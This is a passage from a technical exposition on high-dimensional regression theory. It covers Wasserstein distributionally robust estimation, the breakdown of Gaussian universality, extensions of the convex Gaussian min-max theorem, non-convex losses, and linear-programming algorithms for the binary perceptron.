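Adversarial training gives each observation the same attack budget, whereas distributionally robust regression lets the adversary share one budget among all observations. The latter minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the observed data in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one distribution must be moved to match another. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) derives the limiting error for the linear model. In this analysis, the adversary can move only the features, not the outputs, and movement is measured by Euclidean distance or its square.

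The first case reduces to a familiar penalty. Moving a feature vector a distance t changes its residual by at most t‖x‖, so if the slopes of the loss are at most K in size, the loss rises by at most Kt‖x‖. With an average distance of at most ε, the average loss rises by at most εK‖x‖, and the worst distribution gets arbitrarily close to this bound. The robust fit therefore minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ − aᵢᵀx) + εK‖x‖.

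When ε = ε₀/√n, the penalty stays comparable to the loss, and the four-scalar theorem of Thrampoulidis and colleagues applies. As in that theorem, the error scale α is unique if the minimisers are bounded. Squared loss is excluded because its slopes are unbounded.

With squared distance as the cost, squared loss has a closed form too. The worst expected loss is

(√(mean of rᵢ²) + √ε·‖x‖)².

The adversary makes the longest moves where the residuals are large. Setting the derivative to zero gives Aᵀ(y − Ax) = λx, with λ = √(nε)·‖y − Ax‖/‖x‖. This is ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the fit, so choosing the radius amounts to choosing λ. For δ = 2 and γ = σ = 1, the best ridge penalty is λ = 1. With ε = ε₀/n, this corresponds to ε₀ = √2 − 1, and the squared error is 0.414 as before. For squared loss, this kind of robustness can at best match well-tuned ridge regression.

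Aolaritei and colleagues warn that α may not be unique in their scalar problem for this case. By the argument above for adversarial training, α is unique when there is noise and the radius is positive. The objective is strictly convex in m and s as long as β is positive, and β = 0 would require a fit of zero.

Other losses are harder when the cost is squared distance, because there is usually no equivalent penalty. The adversary's problem is concave only if the radius is small enough, which limits how much robustness one can ask for, especially when there are few observations per parameter. The loss must also be smooth, like Huber's. One then solves two scalar problems, with at most four variables each, and takes the error from the one with the larger value. If the values are equal, the theorem gives only an upper bound. The theorem also requires both solutions to have a smaller error than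 predicting zero.

Penalizing the adversary for each unit of squared distance, instead of setting a limit, leads to a single problem with three scalars and a unique α. But the penalty has to be high, and one must choose a bound on ‖x‖ in advance. A loose bound raises the minimum penalty, possibly above the one that gives the lowest error. Aolaritei and colleagues chose a tight bound in their experiment to avoid this, so their curve was only an upper bound on the error.

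They suggest using the formulas to choose the radius without cross-validation, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. In their test case, δ = 1.25, the noise variance is 0.1, and about 10% of the true coefficients are nonzero, with mean square 1 over all coefficients. For p = 500 and above, the predicted error curves reach their minimum at about the right radius, with results averaged over only five datasets. The formulas depend on the noise distribution and the size of the true coefficients, so one still has to know or estimate both.

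The same example shows how much using Euclidean distance can increase the error. For squared loss, the robust fit is a ridge fit, and the ridge formula gives a squared error of at least 0.186. The lasso's constrained form, with the right bound on Σⱼ|xⱼ|, has an error of at most σ²D/(δ − D) ≈ 0.036, where D ≈ 0.33 for this sparsity. Measuring a feature vector's movement by the largest change in any one coordinate would lead to a penalty on Σⱼ|xⱼ| and could close much of that gap, but the theorems of Aolaritei and colleagues cover only Euclidean movement.

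## What happens when the data are not Gaussian or the problem is not convex?

The CGMT requires Gaussian entries for both of its bounds and convexity for the upper bound. Real features are never exactly Gaussian, and some of the best losses for data with outliers are not convex. The same scalar problem often still gives the error in these cases, but proving it requires other arguments.

### Swapping the entries one at a time

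Suppose each entry of A is 1/√p or −1/√p with equal probability, which gives the same mean and variance as the Gaussian entries. Least squares at δ = 2 still has a limiting squared error of σ², and most of the other formulas also still hold. The limit is the same for many feature distributions with matching means and covariances, a property statisticians call universality.

The usual proof adapts a method that Jarl Lindeberg devised for the central limit theorem. Start with the coin-flip matrix and replace its entries by Gaussian ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the optimal cost per parameter slightly, and one can expand the change in powers of the entry. The first- and second-order terms cancel on average, because the means and variances match. That leaves the third-order term. An entry has size about p^(−1/2), so its cube has size p^(−3/2), and the third derivative of the cost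 per parameter is of order 1/p. There are np entries, which is of order p², so all the replacements together change the expected cost by something of order

p² · p^(−3/2) · p^(−1) = p^(−1/2),

which tends to zero.

This argument requires that the optimal cost be a smooth function of each entry and that no single coefficient or residual be very large. If the loss has corners, one smooths it first. To get from the cost to the error, one repeats the comparison for the minimum over an excluded set, as in the CGMT.

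Zhang and Li do this for linear programs whose entries have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. The solution of a linear program is a corner of a polytope, and it can jump to another corner when A changes slightly, so they compare the matrices on a smooth quadratic program whose solution stays close to the linear program's.

Where universality holds, the scalar problem is the one for Gaussian data, so everything proved about its uniqueness carries over.

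### When the Gaussian formula gives the wrong risk

For universality to extend to general losses, the score aᵀx̂ of a new observation should be approximately Gaussian. When the features are independent, the central limit theorem ensures this unless a few terms dominate the sum.

Here is a case where one does. Let y = a₁ + Z, where the feature a₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and Z is normal with standard deviation ½. The other features are irrelevant, and there are so many observations per parameter that their coefficients are close to zero. Using the absolute loss with a ridge penalty, the coefficient m of a₁ minimises

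E|(1 − m)a₁ + Z| + m²/2.

The solution is m ≈ 0.59, and the expected squared prediction error is about 0.42. If a₁ is instead a standard normal variable, m ≈ 0.54 and the error is about 0.46. The Gaussian formula therefore overestimates the error by 10%. With squared loss the two answers would agree, because the expected loss would depend on a₁ only through its mean and variance.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, propose a general formula for such cases. Two quantities summarise the estimator: its mean x̄ = E[x̂], and the scale s of the random fluctuations around that mean. A new observation's score behaves like

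aᵀx̄ + sG.

The fluctuations spread over many coordinates, so their contribution is Gaussian even if the features are not. The mean x̄ can align with a few non-Gaussian features, and the distribution of aᵀx̄ then depends on theirs. In the example, x̄ has one nonzero entry, m, and s is zero.

To find x̄ and s, they extend the min-max reduction to non-Gaussian features. Let C be the covariance of the features, ρ the penalty and H its matrix of second derivatives at zero. In variables like those of the four-scalar problem, and with the loss averaged over observations, their objective is

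βτ/2 + E[e(aᵀx̄ + sG; τ/β)] + ρ(x̄) − sη/2 − (sβ²/(2n))·tr(C(ηC + sH)⁻¹),

minimised over x̄, s and τ and maximised over β and η. The features enter the envelope with their actual distribution.

The objective is convex-concave in these variables, for the same reasons as before. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume a strongly convex penalty, which makes the objective strictly convex in x̄ and s whenever β and η are positive. So if a saddle point has positive β and η, its x̄ and s are unique.

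Yaakoubi and colleagues link this problem to the estimator through a non-Gaussian version of the CGMT, which they state as a conjecture, so their formulas for x̄ and s are conditional on it. For the distribution of the score, they also assume that the estimator is asymptotically Gaussian.

Their main experiment supports the formula. It uses independent features with two-peaked distributions, n = 50, p = 30, a ridge penalty and a loss that mixes squared and absolute error. With pure squared loss, Gaussian features of the same mean and covariance give the right risk, even though the score is visibly non-Gaussian, but these features give the wrong risk once the loss includes some absolute error. The evidence for this mixed loss is only empirical, because the absolute value has a corner, which the paper's assumptions exclude. Predictions that treat the scores as Gaussian also fail on images of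 handwritten digits.

The problem is also no longer small, since x̄ has p entries. It becomes small again if the features consist of a structured part in a low-dimensional subspace plus independent Gaussian noise. For a ridge penalty, Yaakoubi and colleagues show that x̄ must lie in a subspace of the same low dimension. With two Gaussian classes centred at opposite points, x̄ depends on only one unknown number.

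### A proved correction for random features

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind without relying on a conjecture. It studies random-features regression, with p nonlinear features of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. Earlier work had shown that one can replace the nonlinear features by Gaussian ones when n and p grow in proportion to d. Wen and colleagues let n and p grow in proportion to d² instead. If the response depends on a single direction of the input, the replacement fails in this regime whenever either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

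With that much data, the fit can pick up the square of the input along the relevant direction, so its predictions contain a multiple of (G² − 1)/√2. This variable has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but is positive only 32% of the time. Replacing it with a standard normal variable leaves the squared error unchanged but can change the number of misclassified points.

The remedy is to keep this one non-Gaussian component and make all the others Gaussian. Wen and colleagues prove that the modified model has the correct training and test errors for a large class of losses and responses. Conditional on the non-Gaussian component, the features are Gaussian, so the CGMT applies, with one more random variable inside the expectations. If the response is a quadratic polynomial with random coefficients, no single direction is special and the fully Gaussian model is correct.

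### Several sources with different covariances

Features can also be Gaussian without being independent and identically distributed. If all observations have the same covariance Σ, the CGMT applies as usual after replacing w with Σ^(1/2)w. Suppose instead that k instruments measure different features of the same parameters, and one regression combines all the data. The l-th instrument supplies a matrix A_l = G_lΣ_l^(1/2)/√p. No single change of variables removes all the covariances, so the standard theorem does not apply.

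Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*, extend it to this case. With w_l = Σ_l^(1/2)w and a separate dual vector u_l for each source, the auxiliary problem replaces

Σ_l u_lᵀG_lw_l by Σ_l { ‖u_l‖g_lᵀw_l + ‖w_l‖h_lᵀu_l }.

Gordon's comparison still applies because the difference in covariances is now a sum of k products of the earlier form, each non-negative. The primary problem needs k extra normal variables instead of one, and the symmetry argument that removes them requires all k to be negative. All k are negative with probability 2^(−k), so the factor 2 in the bound becomes 2^k, which is only a constant when k is fixed.

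Each source adds its own pair of lengths, so the number of scalars grows with k but not with p. Deriving the error from the optimal objective value still requires a strict gap around the predicted solution, so uniqueness needs a proof for each application.

### Repeated features

In regression with K outputs, the same feature matrix A multiplies K columns of coefficients. Writing this as one long regression produces a matrix in which every entry of A appears K times. *A Novel Convex Gaussian Min Max Theorem for Repeated Features* (Bosch and Panahi, 2025) derives an auxiliary problem for such matrices. For K outputs with squared loss, it reduces to a minimisation over one symmetric K × K matrix, Q, and a maximisation over two others. Q replaces the error scale, and Q² is the limiting covariance of the errors across outputs. The number of scalar unknowns grows from three with one output to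 165 with ten.

The extension matters when the penalty couples the outputs, for example by favouring solutions that drop a feature from every output at once. If each output has its own penalty, the regressions can be solved separately and the ordinary CGMT gives the error of each.

The expected optimal values of the primary and auxiliary problems can differ in finite dimensions even when the objective is strictly convex-concave, although Bosch and Panahi also state that they are equal in every dimension. For example, when Gxy + x²/2 − y²/2 + y is minimised over a single number x and maximised over a single number y, the expected value is about 0.33 in the primary problem and about 0.31 in the auxiliary one. It is safer to read the theorem as a statement about large dimensions, where their simulations agree with its predictions. They assume a strongly convex penalty, which makes every finite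 fit unique but does not by itself prove that the matrix problem has only one solution.

### Why only the lower bound survives without convexity

Tukey's loss is a standard choice for data with outliers. For a threshold c it is

ℓ(r) = (c²/6)·(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) if |r| ≤ c, and c²/6 otherwise.

The loss resembles ½r² near zero and is constant beyond c. A distant outlier therefore has no influence on the fit, whereas with Huber's loss its influence stays constant however far away it is. This flat tail also makes the loss nonconvex.

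With the residuals r as separate variables, the optimal value of the auxiliary problem is still a lower bound on the training cost. But the upper bound relies on exchanging the minimum and maximum, and that exchange fails. If the dual vector u is chosen first, minimizing over the other variables drives the objective to −∞ for any nonzero u, because Tukey's loss is bounded. The max-min value is therefore zero for any data.

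Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, note that the lower bound is generally not tight. When it is tight, one can prove this by finding coefficients whose training objective reaches the bound.

### Reaching the bound with message passing

The 2025 proof of the replica formula by Vilucchio and colleagues uses a message-passing algorithm to look for a point whose objective value matches the lower bound. The algorithm is built from the solution of the scalar problem, which here has six variables, three minimised and three maximised. It starts at a multiple of the true parameters plus Gaussian noise, and the scalar solution determines the size of each. It can't be run on real data, where the true parameters are unknown, but the proof only needs a point with a low objective value to exist. If the iterations converge, their objective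 value equals the lower bound, so that bound is the minimum.

Convergence depends on the proof's stability condition, which physicists call the replicon condition. Without a penalty, in the notation of the stationary equations, it is

δ·E[(1 − R′)²] < 1, where 1 − R′ = κℓ″/(1 + κℓ″)

and ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss at the fitted residual. One of the stationary equations already fixes the average, E[1 − R′] = 1/δ. For a convex loss, 1 − R′ lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than itself and the left side is at most 1. For least squares it equals 1/δ, the factor by which each step of the fixed-point iteration shrinks the error.

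For a non-convex loss, ℓ″ is negative at some residuals, and 1 − R′ can then be negative and large. Take δ = 4, so that the average is 0.25, and consider two invented cases:

| Share with κℓ″ = 1 | Share with negative curvature | Share with ℓ″ = 0 | δ·E[(1 − R′)²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10%, with κℓ″ = −⅓ | 30% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 10%, with κℓ″ = −0.6 | 10% | 1.7 |

In both cases, only a tenth of the residuals lie where the loss curves downwards. The condition holds in the first case but fails in the second, where the downward curvature is stronger.

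The scalar problem gives the exact minimum of the training cost if the condition holds, the proximal operators are regular enough, and either the coefficients are bounded or the loss and penalty grow fast enough. To get the error, Vilucchio and colleagues add a small multiple t of the squared error to the cost and differentiate the optimal value at t = 0. If the scalar problem had two solutions, with errors 0.2 and 0.5, the derivative would be 0.2 for t just above zero and 0.5 for t just below, so it would not exist at t = 0. They assume that the derivative exists instead of proving that the error is unique. The earlier uniqueness proofs don't apply because they rely on the loss being convex.

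As an application, they compare losses on data with outliers, tuning the loss threshold and a ridge penalty for each. Tukey's loss has a lower error than Huber's in both the predictions and the simulations. The theorem does not quite cover this comparison, because their version of Tukey's loss has a slowly growing extra term far from zero, and because the theorem applies to fixed tuning parameters rather than the best ones.

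If the replicon condition fails, the scalar formula is wrong, but by Gordon's inequality it is still a lower bound on the objective value. Physicists then use much more complicated formulas with "replica symmetry breaking", which do not treat all copies of the problem alike. The 2025 proof does not cover these formulas.

### Counting the local minima

A non-convex cost can have many local minima, so an exact formula for the global minimum may not describe what gradient descent finds. The counting method that Asgari and colleagues used for their uniqueness theorem covers all of these minima. It bounds the expected number with given properties, such as a given error and training cost, by roughly exp(−nΦ), where Φ is a computable rate. Where Φ is positive, the expected number tends to zero, and so does the probability that any such minimum exists. If Φ is zero at a single combination of properties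 and positive everywhere else, all local minima that meet some regularity conditions have the same limiting error.

A negative rate is harder to interpret. Suppose a dataset has exp(n/5) local minima with probability exp(−n/10), and otherwise none. The expected number is exp(n/10), even though a typical dataset has none. The method can therefore rule out local minima but cannot show that they exist.

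Asgari and colleagues prove the favourable case for strictly convex losses. Montanari and Saeed extend it to smooth non-convex losses when δ is large enough. Any limit must then satisfy the familiar stationary equations and the replicon condition, which in their derivation ensures that the cost curves upwards in every direction at the solution. If the equations have a unique solution, every regular local minimum in a bounded region has the same limiting error. The theorem again assumes this uniqueness, and it does not prove that there is only one local minimum, though Montanari and Saeed expect that there is only one.

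Earlier general results needed n to grow like p·log p, so a fixed δ is a real improvement. But the explicit condition for regression is demanding. Its threshold must exceed

9·(1 + 2·log δ),

whatever the loss and the noise, which is possible only for δ above about 90.

Simulations suggest that the true threshold is much lower. For Tukey's loss with p = 200, Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 datasets. Above a certain δ, which depends on the noise level, all the runs on a dataset ended at the same point, while below it they ended far apart. The δ at which this change occurs is consistent with a formula they derived heuristically and state as a conjecture.

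### Linear programs for the binary perceptron

A problem can also be non-convex because of its constraints. The binary perceptron asks for a vector x of p signs, each 1 or −1, such that every entry of Ax is at least some margin k. Here δ is the number of constraints per sign, and for k = 0 solutions exist up to δ ≈ 0.833. They are hard to find because all but a vanishing share of them are isolated from one another. The best guarantee that an efficient algorithm finds a solution had been up to δ ≈ 0.327.

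Zhang and Li study an algorithm that solves a sequence of convex problems. It lets each entry of x range from −1 to 1 and maximises vᵀx for a random direction v, subject to the constraints. Many entries of the solution equal 1 or −1. The algorithm fixes those, lowers the margin slightly, draws a new direction and solves again for the rest. After a fixed number of rounds, a separate rounding procedure chooses the remaining signs.

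The CGMT applies to the first round. The second round reuses the same matrix A, whose entries are no longer Gaussian given the first solution. Zhang and Li compute how far their new distribution is from Gaussian. The difference is small enough that A can be paired with a Gaussian matrix, which depends on the earlier solutions, so that the largest singular value of A minus this matrix tends to zero. Replacing A with the Gaussian matrix changes the optimal value by a negligible amount, so the CGMT applies again.

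Round t then reduces to a deterministic problem in 2t − 1 variables, one for the size of the new solution and two for its relation to each earlier round. Zhang and Li prove that this problem has a unique maximiser, which determines the share of signs fixed in that round and the distribution of the slack in the constraints. The number of variables stays small because the number of rounds does not grow with p.

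Evaluating the recursion numerically indicates that the algorithm succeeds at δ = 0.60, well above the previous guarantee but below the roughly 0.74 that message-passing heuristics reach in experiments. The recursion is exact for this algorithm, but it does not describe the full set of solutions, so we cannot use it to determine where every efficient algorithm must fail.
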